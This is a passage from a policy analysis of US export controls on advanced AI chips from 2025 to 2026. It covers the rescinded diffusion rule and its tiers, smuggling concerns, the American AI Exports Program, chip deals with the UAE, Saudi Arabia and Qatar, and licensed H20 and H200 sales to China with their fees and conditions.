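Liang's statement is good evidence that controls on China had raised DeepSeek's costs, but weak evidence about the 2025 rule, because those controls were already in place and would remain without it. Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers only threefold, which is weak evidence about the rule for the same reason. The controls may have prolonged the Chinese slowdown, but they did not start it, because the first of them dates from October 2022.

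For the second tier, DeepSeek mattered mainly because its training cluster had just over 2,000 chips. A Polish or Indian company could have bought 1,699 H100s every year under the low-volume exception, without a license. The ceilings would have let a capable developer there train a model like DeepSeek's, but not keep up as American companies moved on to clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

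### Allies in the second tier

The European Commission protested on the day the White House announced the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The rule put ten member states in the first tier and 17 in the second. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament objected that this split the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely.

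The rule had almost no immediate effect on Poland. The country had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its allocation through 2027, and most were in universities and research centers, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis by PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. PISM thought the full 50,000 would probably be enough to train a useful model, but not a leading one. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said the limit would not halt Polish AI that year or the next but called it a long-term problem.

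The ranking upset Poles. President Andrzej Duda said, in a translation published by Small Wars Journal, that Poland had ended up among countries that Washington did not consider "the most friendly and secure". The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski took the rule to mean that second-tier countries should "forget about developing their own superintelligence". Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs told the Polish parliament that it had raised the arbitrariness of the decision at hearings in Brussels in January. According to Glueck, an earlier draft had listed 20 partners, and Poland and Switzerland dropped off the list within two weeks.

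BIS's criteria for partners were cooperation on export controls and shared security interests, which did not explain these cases well. PISM found the classification unclear. Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that every country now had a classification for the first time. Before January 2025, Poland could buy chips freely and had no ranking to object to.

Microsoft made the same complaint on commercial grounds. It had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland, and it said that customers in second-tier countries now doubted whether they could buy enough computing power from it in later years. The ceilings could therefore do damage long before anyone reached them. Microsoft asked the administration to abolish the ceilings and stop ranking allies, but to keep the security standards and the limits on how customers could use AI. In effect, it wanted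 to keep the measures against misuse and drop those that governed the distribution of computing power. Keeping the security standards also suited Microsoft, since large cloud companies could meet them more easily than small ones.

CSIS worried most about how wealthy second-tier states would react over time. It expected them to use up their allocations, pool resources with their neighbors, and then invest in their own chips, perhaps based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. These chips would be well behind Nvidia's but good enough for ordinary business use. CSIS compared the rule to the 2019 American sanctions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which convinced Beijing that it had to make its own technology. Brookings likewise expected countries such as India, Israel and Brazil to develop supply chains beyond the reach of American export law.

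Such a project would have taken many years, and a country that designed its own chip would still have needed to make it in an advanced factory that used no American machines or software. The comparison with 2019 is also imperfect, as CSIS acknowledged, because second-tier countries could still buy many American chips. But CSIS's broader point holds. A country that expects tighter limits has reason to reduce its dependence now, even if the present limits do not restrict what it buys.

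Both supporters and critics of the rule proposed giving some second-tier countries a way to obtain more chips. Anthropic wanted those with secure data centers and good export controls to be able to move up a tier or obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. TechNet also favored agreements between governments, and CSIS suggested an intermediate tier with higher allocations. BIS could have answered much of the diplomatic complaint this way while keeping the rule.

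### Smuggling

Anthropic's main argument for a worldwide license requirement was that smugglers already used third countries to get American chips into China. One of its examples was a smuggler who hid about 200 Intel chips for ordinary computers under a false pregnant belly. Another involved 53,000 chips, worth $12 million, that went to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. Those chips were worth about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they cannot have been leading AI chips.

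In a more serious case, prosecutors in Singapore alleged a fraud involving $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia chips. That sum would have bought 15,600 H100s at $25,000 each. Anthropic also cited a press report that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals of more than $100 million.

Glueck dismissed fears of diversion, arguing that cloud companies know where their chips are and what customers do with them. This is a reasonable answer for chips in Oracle's own data centers, but the smuggling cases involved goods that buyers had passed on. Those cases justify checks on buyers and resellers much better than a limit on Microsoft's chips in Warsaw. According to CSIS's reconstruction of the argument for ceilings on everyone, BIS could not watch every data center and so wanted fewer surplus chips in circulation.

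The low-volume exception made the rule easier to evade. It let each company buy just under 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Anthropic valued a purchase of 1,700 at about $40 million and asked BIS to lower the limit, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it. Shell companies with different owners on paper would each have had their own limit, so ten of them could have bought 16,990 H100s in a year, more than the whole sum in the Singapore case would have paid for.

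Anthropic also opposed any pause while the government revised the rule. It said Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of May 15, and that the rush to order H20s showed how they behave when they expect a restriction. CNAS, which shared this worry, asked policymakers to match any revised rule to what BIS could enforce. Anthropic, Microsoft and CSIS all wanted BIS to have more enforcement capacity, so the rule's supporters and critics agreed on this point.

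### The announcement of May 13

Two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It gave its reasons in two sentences of the announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

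Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, ordered its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the withdrawal and later issue a replacement. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, noted that BIS gave no timetable or indication of what the replacement would contain.

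Both reasons came from the critics. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, observed that BIS had aligned itself with industry's complaints. The diplomatic reason was true of Poland and India. In February, President Trump and the Indian prime minister had agreed on a plan to speed up data center construction in India. ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* called the plan "totally incongruent" with the rule. The diplomatic reason was less true of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because the rule would have eased their access to chips.

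BIS gave too little support for the claim about innovation. The rule didn't limit how many chips an American company could install at home or what it could develop with them. It might have harmed innovation indirectly, through the loss of foreign revenue that Brookings described. The paperwork and security costs for companies that wanted to build abroad were much easier to demonstrate.

Some critics of the rule's design also worried about what would follow it. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that negotiating country by country would involve dozens of talks and thousands of licensing decisions, and that the government lacked the staff for them. It said the government might give away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions, or unintentionally block exports because of a backlog of applications.

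### Three guidance documents

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that BIS issued with the announcement. All three concerned China, and none replaced the worldwide license requirement.

The first dealt with advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. It applied General Prohibition 10, a provision of export law that forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that these chips had probably been designed with American software or made with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule covered them, and that their makers probably lacked the necessary licenses. A company in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips might therefore break American law without dealing with any American.

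To keep second-tier buyers from turning to Huawei, the critics had wanted to sell them American chips freely. BIS lifted the ceilings, but it also warned buyers that using Huawei's chips could expose them to penalties. A government that resented its place in the second tier might have found it little more respectful for the United States to claim authority over a Chinese product on that government's own territory.

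The second document was a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese parties. BIS warned companies, including cloud providers, that they might need a license if they knew that a model trained on American chips would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another arms-embargoed country. The 2025 rule's limits on renting out chips to train the largest closed models had been simpler to apply, because they did not depend on the model's purpose. ORF America counted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad among the problems that the withdrawal left unsolved.

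The third document advised companies on how to keep smugglers out of their supply chains. It addressed the problem Anthropic had stressed, but left sellers to spot suspicious buyers themselves. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without a license, as it could before January.

### The January reasons after May

The table compares the reasons that officials gave for the rule in January with BIS's position in May.

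| Reason given in January | Position in May |
|---|---|
| The rule would protect security without stifling innovation | Disputed |
| The tiers would let partners share the benefits of AI | Disputed, as an insult to those partners |
| Controlled chips could reach China through third countries | Accepted, with advice to sellers |
| China could use AI for weapons and military intelligence | Accepted, in the statement on training models |
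| Terrorists and other non-experts could use AI to make weapons | Not addressed |
| Governments could use AI for mass surveillance | Not addressed |
| A thief or hostile state could obtain the weights of a leading model | Not addressed |
| Slower spread would give time to develop safety measures | Not addressed |

In January, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the controls would "not stifle innovation or U.S. technological leadership", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. BIS directly contradicted her in May, but it did not dispute the Biden administration's account of the dangers, and it relied on part of that account when it warned against training models for the Chinese military.

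Officials may still have believed in the dangers that the press release omitted, since a short release cannot answer every argument in a long regulation. They may have thought that the ceilings were too burdensome for the protection they gave, or that other laws dealt with the dangers better. Either position would have been defensible, but BIS did not weigh the burdens against the risks or explain which other measures would address those risks. Its announcement said only that the rule was burdensome and unpopular.

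Glueck, one of the harshest critics, agreed that the government must control the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, as well as frontier models developed outside the United States that might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He wanted BIS to write a narrower rule for those dangers after proper consultation, and thought it could wait 90 days.

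BIS stopped enforcing the control on model weights along with the rest of the rule, without giving a separate reason or mentioning weights in its announcement. The control had little to do with the rule's ranking of Poland or the market for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft hardly discussed it in their public objections. Anthropic, whose own models it might have covered, had asked BIS to keep export restrictions on certain weights.

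## From May 2025: promoting exports of American AI

The Trump administration announced its first large chip deals before it had a written policy on exporting AI. In the week that BIS gave up the 2025 rule, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The policy came on July 23, when Trump issued Executive Order 14320. The order aims to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

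In its AI Action Plan, also from July, the administration told the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. A full stack is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips and data centers to models and finished applications.

The United States now officially justified its AI chip policy on the grounds that it wins if the rest of the world builds on American technology. The Biden White House had wanted this too, but had paired it with caps on what most countries could buy.

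### The argument for selling more

In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues at length for promoting exports of American AI. Other countries will acquire computing power from someone, and the country that supplies most of it gains leverage over the rules for its use. American sales also leave less room for China to extend its influence through technology. Sales made early, before China has many chips to offer, are worth more than later ones because customers find it hard to switch suppliers.

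In an April 2026 Commerce Department press release, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said he wanted the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure to be built on "American technology, standards, and values".

Egan wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, offer other partners computing power somewhat below the frontier, and attach safeguards so that the Gulf states could not overtake the United States. The 2025 rule had much the same aims, but Egan shared its critics' worry that relying so heavily on restrictions could drive allies to other suppliers.

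The evidence on market share fits the argument poorly. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. OpenRouter is only part of the market, since many large customers buy directly from developers. But a shortage of American chips abroad cannot explain much of the shift, because customers could use American models remotely without owning any chips, and the 2025 rule did not restrict that access. Chinese models were cheap and free to download. They also run on American chips, so a country can buy all its hardware from Nvidia and still build its applications on Chinese models.

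It is also hard to persuade other countries to depend on American technology. Egan observed that even close partners were growing wary of relying on it, and the 2025 rule had shown them that Washington was willing to ration it. Chips also keep working after relations worsen. American leverage comes mainly from replacements, software and cloud services, so it is greatest where an American company owns the data center.

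### A catalogue of American AI

The administration promotes AI exports mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched in October 2025. The department first asked the public 28 questions about how to run the program, including which countries should have priority and whether foreign governments or companies should be able to become "trusted partners", and received 238 comments. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), by FDD, a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, welcomed the program as a chance to secure the American lead over China.

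The department invited proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026. Under the terms it published in the Federal Register (2026), companies had to form consortia, each led by an American company, that could supply five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. A consortium did not need a buyer. If the department approved its package, American officials would add it to a menu offered to foreign governments and companies.

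Some of the terms were meant to keep Chinese technology out. No consortium could have members, subcontractors or local partners from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The department also ruled out open-weight models from Chinese developers, even if an American company adapted and ran them. It was less strict about hardware. Applicants had to disclose products from such suppliers, which suggests that some could stay in the package.

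Other terms favored American industry. The department wanted at least 51 percent of the value of the hardware to come from manufacturing in the United States. That target is hard to meet because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, but the department did not automatically reject packages that missed it. Americans also had to own at least 51 percent of the company behind a closed model. In exceptional cases a foreign company could supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country. Fear of misuse does not explain these terms, because assembling a server in Taiwan does not make it more dangerous.

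The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications from industry. That was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The report quotes the Commerce official David Fogel as saying, "This is a race America has to win."

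The government was slower. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported that the rollout had already suffered delays and some confusion by March. The department intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so even companies that applied on the last day could have hoped for an answer by late September. The department named the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026, almost 16 months after the executive order. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now called AI "Super Intelligence".

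Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 consortia. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection gives them access to government support but is not an export contract. The support includes introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and priority referrals for federal financing, which can be loans, guarantees or political risk insurance. Companies still need any license that export law requires, and the department does not promise to grant one. From November 30, companies could also apply for help with a single deal, supplying only the layers the buyer wants.

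By late 2026, the program had produced a list of approved sellers. Whether it will increase exports depends on how many of their sales would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could end up approving deals that companies would pursue without it. CNAS (2025) had asked the department to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver.

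Salesforce, an American software company that leads one of the consortia, is an example of why they worried. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports the company's claim that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Such a company may sell more with an ambassador's help, but it hardly needed a federal program to enter foreign markets.

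### The agreements with the Gulf states

The largest sales went through direct agreements with governments. The May 2025 agreement with the Emirates included a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States was to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi partnership consisted of agreements between companies, with more than $80 billion of AI investment across the two countries. Egan noted in July that the parties were still working out the details, including security measures.

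The first confirmed approvals for the two countries' leading AI companies came six months after the announcements. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized the Emirati company G42 and the state-backed Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) had already reported the decision. G42's share was 7 percent of the number of chips the Emirates were supposed to receive in a single year.

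A year later the Commerce Department (2026) announced a similar agreement with Qatar. The department promised to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028: 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. American companies would therefore control two thirds of the chips and have most of the leverage that export promotion is supposed to bring.

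### The approvals compared with the 2025 ceilings

The November 2025 approvals look large beside the limits that the administration had abandoned. CSIS's conversion puts a GB300 at about 60,000 TPP, so each company's approval comes to

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

| Quantity | TPP | H100-equivalents, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
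| 2025 rule: national validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approval for G42 and for Humain, each | 2.1 billion | 132,600 |
| 2025 rule: national validated end user, from April 2026 | 2.69 billion | 170,000 |
| 2025 rule: national validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Each company could buy more than two and a half times what the 2025 rule would normally have let BIS license to its whole country over three years, and a third more than a national validated end user could have held at the end of 2025. But that ceiling was due to rise. If G42 had obtained national status and held no other controlled chips, the rule would have allowed the same purchase from April 2026, little more than four months after the approval. The law firm Steptoe wrote in May 2025 that the rule would have barred the large orders it expected G42 and Humain to place. That claim was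 too strong for the quantities the department first approved.

It was closer to the truth for the Emirates' full plan. If all 500,000 chips in a year were GB300s, they would total 30 billion TPP, and the Emirates would have needed six national validated end users, each at its 2027 ceiling, to hold them. American cloud companies with universal status could have held some of the chips instead, within their percentage limits.

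The Qatari agreement is harder to compare because the department announced only a number of "advanced chips", without their performance. If QAI's 100,000 chips were H100s, they would total 1.58 billion TPP, well within the 2025 rule's later ceilings. If they were GB300s, the total would be 6 billion TPP, more than a national validated end user could have held in 2027. The price suggests that the chips are powerful. The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", and even $20 billion for 300,000 chips is about $67,000 each, more than twice the price of an H100, although this may include servers and other equipment.

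The unit matters more the longer an agreement lasts, because chips keep improving. Unless the agreement defines the chips more precisely, Qatar could take most of its 300,000 in 2028 and receive far more computing power than the same number of today's chips would provide.

### Which controls survived

The Gulf agreements are a good test of the 2025 rule's provisions, because officials negotiated them to promote exports of American AI and did not have to keep any of those provisions. The table compares the main conditions for validated end users with what the department has announced.

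| Condition in the 2025 rule | Announced terms in the Gulf |
|---|---|
| Physical security of data centers | Required in Qatar |
| Control of remote access, checks on customers | Required in Qatar |
| Regular reports to BIS | Required of G42 and Humain |
| No use for censorship or unlawful surveillance | Not mentioned |
| No dependence on Chinese AI chips or networking equipment | Not mentioned |
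| No training of the largest closed models without permission | Not mentioned |
| Published ceilings in TPP | A separate number for each deal |

G42 and Humain probably accepted much the same security terms as Qatar. The department imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements" on both companies and described the Qatari terms as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. BIS is to monitor compliance in all three countries.

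Of the controls that survived, checks on customers show most clearly that the government still had security concerns. A government interested only in market share would let a data center in Abu Dhabi rent American chips to anyone who paid, including Chinese companies, since every customer would add to American sales. Rules about who may use the chips make sense only if some users are dangerous. The November 2026 press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* commits the United States both to spreading its technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" and to preventing uses that threaten national security.

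The contracts may still include the conditions on surveillance, even if these did not appear in a press release. If they don't, the administration kept the part of the argument about misuse that concerns China and dropped the part about what the buyer's own government might do. This would be a significant loss in the Gulf, where the buyers include state-backed companies and the governments are not democracies.

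Nothing replaced the ceilings for most of the second tier. But Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar still came under the 2023 license requirement, which gave BIS leverage in negotiations, and the numbers in the resulting agreements served as ceilings there. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS extended a license requirement to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries in November 2026 but exempted American companies that met reporting conditions. The exemption again favored American ownership over a limit on the total number of chips.

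The limit on where companies could train frontier models also seems to be gone. A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could hold clusters as large as those BIS had wanted to keep in first-tier countries, and none of the announcements reserves frontier training for the United States. Egan's safeguards against the Gulf states overtaking the United States would have to come from the pace of licensing, which the government can slow at any time.

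### Whether export promotion is a structural framing

Export promotion is about the distribution of power between states. Part of its reasoning is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because incentives can produce the outcome without anyone intending it. A hospital in Brazil does nothing wrong by picking the cheapest AI system, but if thousands of buyers make the same choice, one country may end up setting the technical standards for everyone, which would make it harder for later buyers to choose differently.

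Promoting American exports, however, does not address a structural concern about lock-in. Someone with that concern would worry about the world's dependence on any single supplier, including the United States, and would want common standards or several competing suppliers. The administration wants the lock-in and objects only to China benefiting from it. The administration's terms also favor American models over French or Japanese ones, whose makers nobody regards as adversaries.

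Export promotion is therefore better understood as competition for power, one of the three explanations for the 2025 rule's treatment of China. It differs from the January version mainly in how success is measured. In January 2025, BIS measured the American lead by who could train the best models, so it tried to keep the largest clusters in the United States. Under the new policy, the lead is measured by the number of customers for American AI. The two measures can conflict, because every large cluster sold to the Gulf adds to American market share and narrows the gap in computing power.

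The new reason also does little to address racing, which the structural framing treats as a danger. Fogel called exports a race that America had to win, and used this as an argument for going faster. Neither the program's terms nor the announced agreements include anything a rival could match or verify in exchange for slowing down.

### Negotiated deals or published rules

The best argument for negotiating is that the 2025 rule treated very different countries alike. A negotiator can take into account Qatar's money, energy and long security relationship with the United States, and can ask for something in return. The department presented the Qatari agreement as a successor to a May 2025 economic partnership that includes direct investment in the United States. Steptoe notes that the Biden administration also used this method in 2024, when it let G42 have chips on condition that the company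 improve its security and reduce its partnerships with Chinese technology firms.

The government can also approve a deal in stages. It approved 35,000 chips for G42 when the plan was for hundreds of thousands a year, so it could still refuse the next batch if the company broke the terms. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, described the sale as part of what he called "Compute Diplomacy", a broader approach that uses access to chips as a tool of foreign policy.

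The main drawback is secrecy. Anyone could read the 2025 rule and learn how many guards a data center needed or how often its owner had to report. When the department approved the sales to G42 and Humain, people familiar with the matter would not describe the specific security conditions, Hawkins reported for Bloomberg in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Without knowing the terms, Congress and the public cannot easily tell whether a company has broken them, or whether negotiators accepted weaker security in exchange for a larger investment.

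Enforcement also gets harder as the number of deals grows. Steptoe warned that case-by-case arrangements could fragment the export control system and make it easier to divert chips to blacklisted companies. BIS has to monitor each agreement on its own terms, and smugglers can exploit whichever is weakest. In July 2026, officials were already worried that the Commerce and State Departments had too few people for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

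Negotiation has also been slow. G42 and Humain waited six months for their first approvals, and Qatar waited 18 months after its economic partnership for an agreement on chips. Under the 2025 rule, BIS had aimed to decide on universal status within 30 days. Countries with less to offer than Qatar may wait even longer. Steptoe thought that places like the European Union might respond to deal-making by speeding up their own AI industries.

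Most of these drawbacks come from keeping the terms secret and writing new ones for each buyer. The department could negotiate without doing either. It could publish one set of security and human rights conditions for every large buyer and bargain only over quantities and investment. It would keep most of its flexibility, and a bank deciding whether to finance a data center in Riyadh would know what the owner had to do to keep its license.

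## April 2025 onward: licensed sales of AI chips to China

Selling AI chips to China required a new licensing policy, whereas sellers to the Gulf states could already expect approval. In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened controls on China by restricting a chip called the H20. By January 2026 it was ready to license a chip almost seven times as powerful, in exchange for a 25 percent payment to the government.

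### The H20, April to October 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below BIS's 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15 percent of an H100's, but its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes of data a second, compared with the H100's 3,350. A chip running a trained language model has to reread the weights from memory for each piece of text it produces, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them, which its TPP did not show.

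On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. BIS notified the company directly and did not publish a rule. In an April 15 filing, Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

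On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks with China over rare earth magnets. He also said that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Neither remark addressed the risk that officials had cited in April.

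In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. A voluntary payment might avoid both prohibitions, but a payment required for a license is hard to call voluntary. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

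The question hardly mattered in practice, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after summoning Nvidia in late July over alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, whereas Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth before the April restriction.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it computes at the same speed as an H100, though it has more and faster memory. Trump gave economic reasons for the policy. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying it would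 support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. For eligible chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which has no presumption either way. Eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

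| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the MI325X and well below the B200, part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. BIS also added a limit on memory bandwidth, which corrected the weakness in TPP that the H20 had exposed.

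The exporter must also show that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts American sales from the product's launch until the date of the application. If American customers had bought two million H200s by then, Nvidia could send up to one million to China. The limit is therefore high for a popular older chip and zero for a chip designed only for China, such as the H20, because it has no American sales.

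Exporters must give assurances that their sales to China will not delay any American order for the same chip or the company's other advanced chips, and will not use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, the second assurance would all but prevent Nvidia from having new H200s made for China while American customers are waiting for Blackwell chips, because TSMC makes both with closely related processes. Nvidia could much more easily sell H200s that TSMC had already made.

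A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must test each shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. It must confirm the chip's performance, including its TPP and memory bandwidth. These tests can reveal that a seller is shipping a stronger chip than the license allows, but not how the buyer will use the chips.

The conditions on users are meant to address that problem. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. The Chinese buyer must check its customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include much of its customer base. BIS expected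 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

Chinese cloud companies must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Several of these companies, including Alibaba, publish the weights of their models. If publishing counts as a transfer, they would need BIS's agreement to publish the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. The 2025 rule had exempted published weights everywhere, so BIS may have become stricter on this point.

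The weakness of all these conditions is that compliance is hard to verify. BIS reserved the right to check an applicant's statements by any method, but it cannot inspect a data center in Shenzhen without the Chinese government's cooperation. It therefore relies on information from the exporter, who in turn relies on the buyer.

### An import tariff on exported chips

The government collects the 25 percent, which BIS's rule does not mention, through a tariff that Trump imposed in the same week as the rule under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance thresholds.

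A tariff on imports can raise money from exports to China only if the chips enter the United States first. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally ship it from there straight to the customer. But Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and that chips sent to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. The testing must also take place in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the country, pay the 25 percent tariff, have them tested and then ship them to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of this route.

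The import duty formally avoids the August problem, since it is neither a tax on exports nor a license fee. A court might still look past the form, because these chips are imported only to be exported again. But someone would have to sue, and the companies paying the duty may have little reason to, since they wanted permission to sell.

The duty also differs from a share of revenue because it depends on the chip's declared value at the border, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. It works only if the exporter cannot reclaim it, as companies often can when they re-export goods.

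### Approvals in Washington, restrictions in Beijing

Export license data are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the license applications for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26 percent, between December 2025 and May 2026. Under the cap, BIS could have approved all 3.4 million only if American customers had bought at least 6.8 million of the same chips.

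The largest publicly known approval was for Tencent, with 150,000 chips, followed by 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licenses for national security. He referred to chips sent to China, but the committee's figures cover all chips approved for sale, whether or not they were delivered.

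McGuire's criticism needs a second qualification. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Being on that list also does not by itself prohibit exports to a company. BIS uses its own lists and its own definition of a military user, and the Commerce Department defended its approach by pointing to the rule's security conditions. However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

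Few of the chips reached mainland China. When BIS issued its rule, the White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible.

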